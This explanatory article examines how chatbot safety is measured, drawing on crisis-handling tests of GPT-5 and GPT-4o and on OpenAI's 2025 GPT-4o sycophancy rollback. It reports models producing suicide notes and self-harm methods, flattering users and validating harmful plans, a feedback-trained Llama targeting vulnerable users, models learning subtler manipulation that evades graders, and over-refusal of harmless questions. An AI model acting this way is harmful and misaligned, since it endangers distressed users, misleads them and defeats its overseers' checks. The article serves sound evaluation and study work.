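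Signs of a mental health emergency appear in few messages, which helps explain how such a serious subject could lack a test. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one, so a developer has to search for such conversations. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 700 per million, show these signs, and that 1,500 per million have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap somewhat.

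### An outside comparison with GPT-4o

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger regulation of technology companies, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published in October 2025. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

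Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* gives some of the prompts. When CCDH asked for a fictionalized suicide note addressed to parents, GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote one. When CCDH asked for common self-harm methods, GPT-4o told the user to get help, while GPT-5 listed six. GPT-5 also gave advice on hiding an eating disorder, which GPT-4o had refused.

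These are worrying answers, but the totals are weaker evidence that GPT-5 was worse overall. If the two sets of answers are independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(2 × 0.479 × 0.521 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.064

Here 0.479 is the share of the two models' combined answers that were harmful, and 0.521 is the share that were not. The observed difference of 0.092 is about 1.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's harmful-answer rate minus GPT-4o's runs from −3 to +22 percentage points. By the formula given earlier, CCDH would have needed about 465 answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

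Both models responded to the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could give a clearer answer. The totals show only that the prompts on which GPT-5 did worse outnumber those on which GPT-4o did worse by 11. If GPT-5 did worse on 11 prompts and GPT-4o on none, the McNemar test gives p = 0.001, which is strong evidence of a regression. At 18 prompts against 7, the result is still significant (p = 0.043). At 19 against 8, it is just above the 5% threshold (p = 0.052). GPT-5 does worse in every example that Landymore and Quinn give, so the examples do not show how often GPT-4o did worse.

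*Beyond Simulations*, a later study that reran CCDH's prompts, describes a set of only 30. If CCDH collected its 120 answers by using each prompt several times, the pairs are not independent and these p-values are too low.

CCDH's earlier report on GPT-4o is another reason for caution. *Fake friend*, published in August 2025, classed 638 of 1,200 answers as harmful, or 53%, the same rate CCDH reported for GPT-5 in October. GPT-4o's rate in the October test was about ten points lower, so CCDH's two results for GPT-4o differ by as much as its October results for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The prompts or grading may have changed between the two tests, and chance may also have played a part.

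### Invitations to continue

CCDH also reported that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. This difference is too large to be due to chance. CCDH accused OpenAI of trading safety for user retention.

Whether an invitation is harmful depends on what the model offers. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a separate test in which researchers used an account in the name of Mimi, a fictional 13-year-old. When they asked for a goodbye note from Mimi to her parents, ChatGPT wrote a fictional one and then offered a short analysis of the warning signs in it. After giving an extremely restrictive diet, it offered a less restrictive one.

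Neither offer is as bad as offering more dangerous detail, but a second weight-loss plan is still a poor thing to suggest to a child who has been asking about extreme dieting. Asking why she wanted to lose weight would have been much better. A count of invitations does not distinguish between these replies, because they all keep the conversation going.

GPT-4o's low rate of invitations may not be typical of the model either. *Fake friend* found follow-up suggestions in 47% of GPT-4o's harmful answers.

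### OpenAI's reply

Landymore quotes OpenAI telling The Guardian that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October". Those improvements included the October 3 model, parental controls and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI also said that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through its API, the interface that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, instead of through ChatGPT.

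The first objection is fair for ChatGPT as it was in mid-October. But people had used the August version for the previous two months, and OpenAI's own tests soon confirmed that this version often handled distress badly.

The second objection matters because ChatGPT has safeguards that the API may lack. OpenAI said that month that a router in ChatGPT checks for signs of acute distress and passes those parts of a conversation to a model better suited to them. An API test does not include this protection, so it could overstate the danger to ChatGPT users. The test is still relevant to people who use other companies' products built on the same model.

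CCDH ran its test with Mimi's account in ChatGPT itself on September 16, 2025. The researchers obtained suicide notes and instructions for extreme dieting, in some cases after giving an innocent-sounding reason for the request, so the safeguards at the time did not reliably block such answers. But CCDH reported only the 20 most harmful answers to OpenAI, and that selection does not give a failure rate to compare with the API test.

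Later evidence on the difference between the app and the API is also inconclusive. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found ChatGPT's app safer than its API, but the two were running different models.

### What counts as harm

In the test with Mimi's account, CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder. It also counted answers that presented such behavior as positive or normal. This definition is so broad that a general fact about suicide methods could count as enabling information even if the answer urges the user to call a helpline. According to Quinn, GPT-5 often put warnings next to the risky content, and CCDH dismissed them as a "token gesture".

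CCDH is right that a warning does not remove dangerous information. But a broad definition groups together answers that could do very different amounts of harm. A list of warning signs for parents might mention the same facts as an answer that helps a teenager hide an illness.

The fictional goodbye note is harder to classify. A novelist could have a good reason to ask for one, and it need not contain any information about methods, but someone planning suicide could use it as a draft. Safe-completion training teaches a model to leave out technical detail, but that does not make this kind of answer safe for that person. The prompt asked for a note from Mimi, the name on the account, and ChatGPT treated her as a character in a presentation.

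MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarizes CCDH's broader conclusion that safe completions prevent unsafe answers less effectively than refusals did. CCDH's results are consistent with this, but GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides their safety training.

*Beyond Simulations* shows how much a result can change when someone else repeats the test. The researchers gave each of the 30 prompts to GPT-5 about 100 times through the API. After each answer, they added an innocent-sounding reason for the request and recorded the next reply. GPT-4o judged the responses using a slightly edited version of CCDH's definition of harm.

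| Subject | Harmful first answers, GPT-5 | Harmful answers after the added reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 13% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 34% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 45% |
| All three | 20% | 31% |

Both totals are far below CCDH's 53%. The rerun had many more answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in grading probably explain much of it, although the model's settings may also have differed. The researchers did not run the prompts on GPT-4o, so their results cannot show whether GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. They did test GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, and 52% of its first answers were harmful, a much higher rate than GPT-5's.

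The added reason barely changed GPT-5's answers about suicide and self-harm, but it nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers about eating disorders. OpenAI's October table has no separate row for eating disorders, so a model could improve on self-harm and get worse on eating disorders without the table showing it.

### What clinicians thought of the October model

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 answers from difficult conversations and compare the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. This check did not depend on an autograder.

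| Subject | Reduction in undesired answers from GPT-4o | Answers reviewed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 677 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 |

This is the best published evidence that the October model handled distress better than GPT-4o. It provides little information about the August model, which the clinicians did not compare with GPT-4o.

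OpenAI gave only relative reductions, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 30.5% or from 10% to 6.1%. If half of the 677 answers came from each model, the first fall would be highly significant, but the second would have a p-value of about 0.06, leaving some doubt about whether it was due to chance. The true rates were probably fairly high, since OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations.

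The clinicians were also not fully independent. They came from a network OpenAI had assembled, and more than 170 members of that network helped with this work by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. Clinicians who helped define a good answer might prefer the model that learned from their advice, and OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model had written each answer.

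Combining these reductions with the automated scores would be a mistake. About 7% of the October model's mental health answers failed the automated grading. If clinicians had also rejected 7%, a 39% reduction would put GPT-4o's failure rate at about 12%, far below the August GPT-5's 73%. That would contradict OpenAI's claim that the August GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o. The most likely explanation is that the clinicians and the autograder graded different conversations or applied different standards.

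### Disagreement between experts

The clinicians often disagreed with one another. OpenAI reports that two clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which it describes as fair reliability.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each expert rejected half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and OpenAI's figures would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected only 20%, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI does not publish the rejection rates, so agreement beyond chance could be moderate or very low.

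Disagreement among experts also limits how closely an autograder can match them. When two experts disagree about an answer, any yes-or-no grade will contradict one of them. Experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even the best possible grader would match them only about 86% to 89% of the time on average. An automated score of 0.926 therefore does not mean that a typical clinician would approve of 92.6% of the answers.

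Experts can agree much more closely when the question is narrower. In *Beyond Simulations*, psychologists reviewed conversations to decide whether the user had expressed a risk of suicide or self-injury and, if so, whether the AI had provided crisis resources. The two reviewers agreed in 332 of 343 cases (97%). It is usually clear whether a reply contains a helpline number, but experienced clinicians can disagree about whether it came at the right moment or the rest of the reply was kind.

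A developer can therefore get a more reliable score by grading replies on simpler questions, but those questions may miss what makes a reply helpful. One compromise is to grade specific points separately, such as whether the model noticed the risk, avoided dangerous detail and encouraged the user to seek human support. OpenAI says its new tests rate answers on several safety conditions, but the published table gives only one number per category.

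### Rare failures and small test sets

*Beyond Simulations* argues that most published tests are too small to find rare but serious failures. In its own simple test, all 2,000 of GPT-5's replies were safe, but the test used only 20 blunt requests, each repeated 100 times. Repeating them measures the failure rate for those 20 requests precisely, but doesn't show how the model would answer less obvious ones, such as CCDH's.

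To see how failures occur in practice, the researchers examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, an AI product designed for mental health support. An AI judge flagged 800 conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed flagged conversations that Ash's separate risk detector had missed. In three of them, the user had mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources. The psychologists found no such cases involving suicide.

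Three failures in 800 flagged conversations is a rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, a tester would need about 800 similar conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 30 conversations, the chance would be only about 11%.

The true rate may be higher, because no psychologist read the conversations that the AI judge had not flagged. The researchers describe their estimate as a lower bound. They also looked only for missing crisis resources, so a conversation could pass and still go badly in other ways. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, worked for the company that makes Ash.

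One of the three failures shows the opposite problem. Ash calmed a user who had an urge to self-harm but didn't give a helpline number. The user later commented that the urge had passed and that the conversation had helped. One grateful comment doesn't prove that the reply was safe, and including a helpline number would have done no harm. But if replies were judged only on whether they included a helpline number, this conversation would be grouped with one in which the AI ignored the user's distress.

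### When a refusal fails the person asking

A refusal can withhold dangerous information and still leave the user worse off. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may want to talk or to know what to do next, and often aren't asking for anything a safety policy forbids. If the model only declines to discuss these thoughts, they get no support after taking the difficult step of bringing them up. Some may then avoid telling a friend or doctor, and others may turn to websites that encourage suicide.

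In the conversations OpenAI presents as good examples, the model refuses part of what the user wants but continues to help. In one, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model doesn't support the delusion and says plainly that this isn't possible. It then suggests a calming exercise, mentions doctors, friends and a crisis line, and asks which part feels most frightening.

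There is a good case for refusing, too. When someone in crisis asks for a method of self-harm, withholding it matters more than anything else in the reply. A chatbot that is always willing to talk could also replace people who could visit or call for help. These are strong reasons to refuse dangerous information, but much weaker reasons to refuse to talk about the distress.

*Beyond Simulations* also measured how caution varies with risk. The researchers asked each model 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated the questions by risk in an earlier study. The table shows how often the models answered directly. A reply that only referred the user elsewhere did not count as a direct answer.

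| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers, GPT-5 | Direct answers, Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 became more cautious as the questions became riskier, although it still answered a third of the high-risk questions directly. Ash almost never answered the most dangerous questions, but it also avoided nearly all the safest ones, which were mostly requests for public statistics. The low-risk group included a question about how to help a suicidal friend. Someone asking this needs advice immediately, and an evasive reply could put the friend at greater risk.

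The same caution probably contributed to Ash's much better result on CCDH's prompts, where only 6% of its first answers were harmful. The table shows that Ash also left harmless questions unanswered. A reader who saw only the 6% figure would miss this and consider Ash far safer than GPT-5. Ash may have had good reason to be more careful, since its users come to it for mental health support, and an indirect reply can still be caring. The researchers did not test whether users found these replies helpful.

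In an October 2025 post that Quinn quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without such problems. He added that OpenAI had now mitigated the serious issues and would safely relax the restrictions in most cases. That plan depends on recognizing vulnerable users, and OpenAI says that conversations that raise mental health concerns are difficult to detect.

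### Later tests of referrals and alerts

Independent tests of the updated model were less reassuring than OpenAI's scores. The Guardian's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?* describes inconsistent answers to prompts that suggested a risk of suicide. Some answers offered sympathy and a crisis line, but others gave potentially dangerous information to a user who had just mentioned losing a job. A few examples cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that the October improvements did not remove the problem.

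Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Those chatbots would score well on a test that measured only whether they recognized distress.

OpenAI has since added protections for younger users, including alerts meant to tell parents when a child may be in danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts used before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Some protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some got worse under the new mode. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts, but no alert arrived.

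CCDH reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children harmful, and 82% when researchers used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards. It also said ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) adds that the alerts varied across the four countries tested.

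The 41% cannot be compared directly with the 53% from 2025, because the newer test simulated child users in ChatGPT and the older one used the API. CCDH also has a stake in the results, since it says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. But the failed alerts are easier to verify than a judgment about harm, and two organizations found them separately. OpenAI's category scores would not reveal this failure, because they measure the model's behavior and the alerts are a separate part of the product.

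## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o rollback

A few months before GPT-5, OpenAI released another model with a serious fault that none of its launch tests measured. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it much more sycophantic, so that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the mistake in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

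Some of the flattery was merely annoying, but OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item that cites Bloomberg, describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

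### What the update changed

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals. These cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the trained model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

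The two posts differ slightly on the cause. In the first, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post includes an experiment that removes one change at a time. The new approval signal is therefore a likely contributor, but how much it contributed is unknown.

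### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compared users' ratings, preferences and usage for the new and old versions. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

But a few of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Others worried about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

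OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to get a thumbs-up from users and then tested whether users gave it one. A model that had learned to flatter users for approval would do well on that test.

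No launch test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Someone who wants praise for a reckless plan usually isn't malicious, and the praise needn't contain forbidden information. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, but it admitted personal advice had not been a primary focus, because it had seen much less of this use a year earlier.

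### How a small weight can reverse a ranking

The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them up:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is a reward and each w is its weight. Suppose the existing weights add up to 1, and a developer adds an approval reward with weight v. The existing weights don't change, but their combined share of the total falls to 1 ÷ (1 + v). With v = 0.25, it falls from 100% to 80%.

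OpenAI hasn't published its weights or the exact formula, so this example uses invented numbers. A user plans to quit their job tomorrow and put all their savings into a friend's business. One answer kindly points out the risks and asks how long the user could manage without an income. The other calls the plan brave and tells the user to trust their instincts.

| Answer | Existing reward | Approval | Total with v = 0.25 |
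|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.900 |
| Praises the plan | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.925 |

Adding the approval reward changes which answer training favors, from the careful one to the praise, even though approval makes up only a fifth of the total weight.

The flattering answer outranks the careful one when v, the weight on approval, is greater than g ÷ a, where g is the careful answer's lead on the existing reward and a is the flattering answer's lead on approval. Here g is 0.10 and a is 0.50, so any weight above 0.20 reverses the ranking. If the user had instead named the wrong capital of Australia, the correct answer might lead by 0.80 on the existing reward and trail by only 0.20 on approval, so the weight would have to exceed 4.

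By the same arithmetic, changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose two changes each add a reward with a weight of 0.15, and the flattering answer scores 0.50 higher than the careful one on both rewards. Either change alone adds 0.075 to the flattering answer's relative score, too little to overcome the careful answer's lead of 0.10. Together they add 0.15, which puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

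Adding the rewards together also lets high user approval make up for a very bad score elsewhere. Safe-completion training multiplies its rewards instead, so a zero for safety makes the total reward zero.

### Why the harm falls in personal conversations

Approval is most likely to mislead training when people strongly want a particular answer and a grader can't easily see what's wrong with it. This often happens in emotional conversations. For example, someone angry with their sister may welcome encouragement to send her a cruel message, and each sentence of the encouragement can sound supportive.

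In medical conversations, users often rate the answer long before they know whether the advice was good. A person who wants to stop taking a medicine may be grateful to hear that this is fine, then become ill weeks later. Someone with a delusion may take agreement as proof and a gentle correction as another refusal to listen.

Breaking down the approval ratings by subject wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose 2% of conversations involve a risky personal decision, and a sycophantic update raises approval from 60% to 80% in those conversations and from 80% to 82% in all others. Overall approval rises from 79.6% to about 82%. Anyone who checked the risky conversations separately would find that approval rose most there.

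Data from Anthropic's Claude suggest that this happens in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, most often through sycophantic validation.

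The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that thumbs-up ratings would be a poor way to find these conversations. It doesn't prove that distortion caused the approval, since people who rate conversations may be unusual and the classifiers mostly measured potential harm. Waiting for users to change their minds might not help much either. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most of those users still held the beliefs at the end of the conversation.

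In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage users who would reward it for doing so.

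The team then made only 2% of the users susceptible to this and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Real users don't give such clear clues, and the researchers acknowledged that their simulated ratings weren't always realistic.

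### How much sycophancy comes from people's preferences

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem begins with human ratings. An earlier analysis of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a large public collection of human preferences, found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred (summarized in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026).

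*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training can enlarge such a preference. In its idealized version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In the simple case where every answer that agrees with a user's mistake earns d more reward than every answer that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd). If the model originally agreed 10% of the time, it will agree 23% of the time when βd = 1 and 45% of the time when βd = 2. If it originally agreed only 0.1% of the time, the rate stays below 1% in both cases. Sycophancy therefore grows most where the original model was already inclined to agree with mistakes.

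Shapira and colleagues also tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They gave several models factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, along with 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Optimizing a single reward can therefore make a model less truthful on a large minority of questions even as it becomes more truthful on most.

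Human preferences are similarly uneven. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared pairs of answers in three collections of human ratings. For each collection, they subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable answer from how often raters preferred the more agreeable one.

| Source of ratings | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
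|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers acting as users) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (real users comparing models) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was appropriate because users are often right. But in Chatbot Arena, the collection most like ChatGPT's ratings, raters strongly preferred agreement where the user's moral claim was invalid. Their preference for agreement was also greater in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8). In the HH-RLHF ratings, it was smaller in high-stakes conversations (2.9) than in low-stakes ones (12.5). The preference for agreement therefore depends on who gives the ratings and in what setting.

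Other evidence points to earlier stages of training as a source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one of the other five, the rate at which SmolLM3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected fell from 53.4% to 48.0%.

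This is good evidence that human approval isn't the only cause. But the models were small, and their developers trained them on prepared comparisons, while OpenAI's new signal came from ratings in ChatGPT. The findings also fit OpenAI's account fairly well. GPT-4o may have picked up a sycophantic tendency early in training, which the primary reward suppressed until the April update weakened that reward.

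### Training a model to sound warm

A model can become more sycophantic even without a reward for approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) tested what happens when developers change only a model's style. The final version appeared in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

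The researchers took 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. Both the original and the warm models answered questions from four tests.

| Test | What it covers | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
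|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 points higher on average, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The difference was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and tells them they're right.

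The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks of broad knowledge (MMLU) and math (GSM8K), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests on AdvBench at similar rates. A developer who checked only knowledge, math and refusals would have concluded that warmth training had almost no downside.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to rule out a side effect of retraining itself. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This makes warmth the most likely cause, though the two styles could differ in other ways. The researchers note that commercial developers may use methods that preserve accuracy, and that people may rarely express sadness while asking a factual question.

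The study involved no user ratings, so it doesn't reproduce the GPT-4o update. But it does show that making a model friendlier can change its answers in other ways. OpenAI had described the April update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems, such as those involving personality, deception or reliability, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how OpenAI later withheld a model over its behavior, though that model had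 scored poorly on formal tests.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first. But long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and a user who still believes a comforting falsehood may remain satisfied.

OpenAI also planned more personalization, including a choice of personalities. This could help users who want blunt answers, but it could also make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

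When training GPT-5, OpenAI also graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Its April changes to GPT-4o's system prompt were quick to make, but OpenAI noted that such changes affect a model's answers less than further training does.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
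| Change in prevalence from GPT-4o, free users | – | −69% | not reported |
| Change in prevalence from GPT-4o, paid users | – | −75% | not reported |

The offline sycophancy score fell by 64% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. OpenAI measured the changes in prevalence online, using a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. It called these figures preliminary and didn't publish the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after. Still, the offline and online results are close, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to prepared conversations.

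### When a test becomes a training target

Before the rollback, a sycophantic answer could pass every formal check and earn a higher reward. With a test alone, OpenAI would only have detected the problem. Adding a sycophancy score to the reward directly trains the model to avoid such answers, and the GPT-5 results suggest that it worked.

A score used in training is no longer an independent check. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 replies are sycophantic, and a grader catches 80 but misses 20 subtler ones. Training cuts the obvious cases from 80 to 24, but the model also learns subtler flattery, so the missed cases rise from 20 to 40. The measured rate falls by 70%, while the true rate falls by only 36%, from 100 to 64 per 1,000.

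Williams and colleagues saw signs of this problem in experiments. When they used AI judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behavior only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

OpenAI hasn't said whether the same grader scored GPT-5's answers in training, in the offline test and in live traffic. If so, all three could miss the same problems. A developer can reduce this risk by testing with conversations and graders that weren't used in training, and by having people read a sample of the replies that passed.

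A penalty for sycophancy can also discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right. If a user correctly suspects that a medicine is making them ill, the model should agree. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a penalty only when the model agrees with a false belief. In the simple case described earlier, where agreement earns d more reward, the ideal penalty is d, which stops training from increasing agreement without pushing the model to disagree more than it did at the start. But the grader has to identify which beliefs are false. That's fairly easy when the belief is about the capital of Australia and much harder when a user says their partner is manipulating them. They also warn that a model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

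Targeting a narrow problem can also leave closely related ones unfixed. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o at launch, but its August version still did badly on the mental health and emotional reliance tests that OpenAI added in October.

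## Why fixed tests, simulated conversations and live traffic disagree

OpenAI's prepared test and its measurements of live traffic showed similar reductions in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Its results for mental health, self-harm and sexual content have been less consistent. In three releases between November 2025 and August 2026, one kind of test pointed to worse behavior in a sensitive subject while another showed no change or an improvement.

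### Four ways to measure the same behavior

Suppose a developer wants to know how a new model treats users who mention suicide. It can find out in four ways.

| Method | What goes in | What the grader checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversation | A prepared conversation that stops where the model has to reply | One new reply | How the user would react, and how common such conversations are |
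| Simulated user | A language model that plays the user and reacts to each reply | Every reply the model writes | How real people behave, and how common such conversations are |
| Replayed conversation | A real conversation with an older model, cut off after one of the user's messages | One new reply | How users would react to the new model, and very rare failures |
| Live traffic | Whatever people write to the new model | A sample of the replies they received | Rare failures, unless the sample is very large |

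A fixed conversation gives every model the same task, which makes comparisons easy. But the new model has to continue from replies it didn't write. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its offline conversations are typically very long and contain undesired behavior from past models in earlier turns. The score therefore partly measures how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes.

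A simulated user responds to what the model says, so the model's mistakes can affect the rest of the conversation. If it answers a hint of suicidal thinking badly, the next message may be more desperate. However, two models never get quite the same conversation. OpenAI also designs its simulated users to be adversarial, so they may push harder or more cleverly than most people would.

Only replayed conversations and live traffic can show how often something goes wrong in ordinary use. Live traffic shows this more directly, but only after real people have received the bad replies. Live traffic also includes the effects of the product's filters and other safeguards, so a model can get worse while the product built on it stays the same.

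### Tests made from old failures

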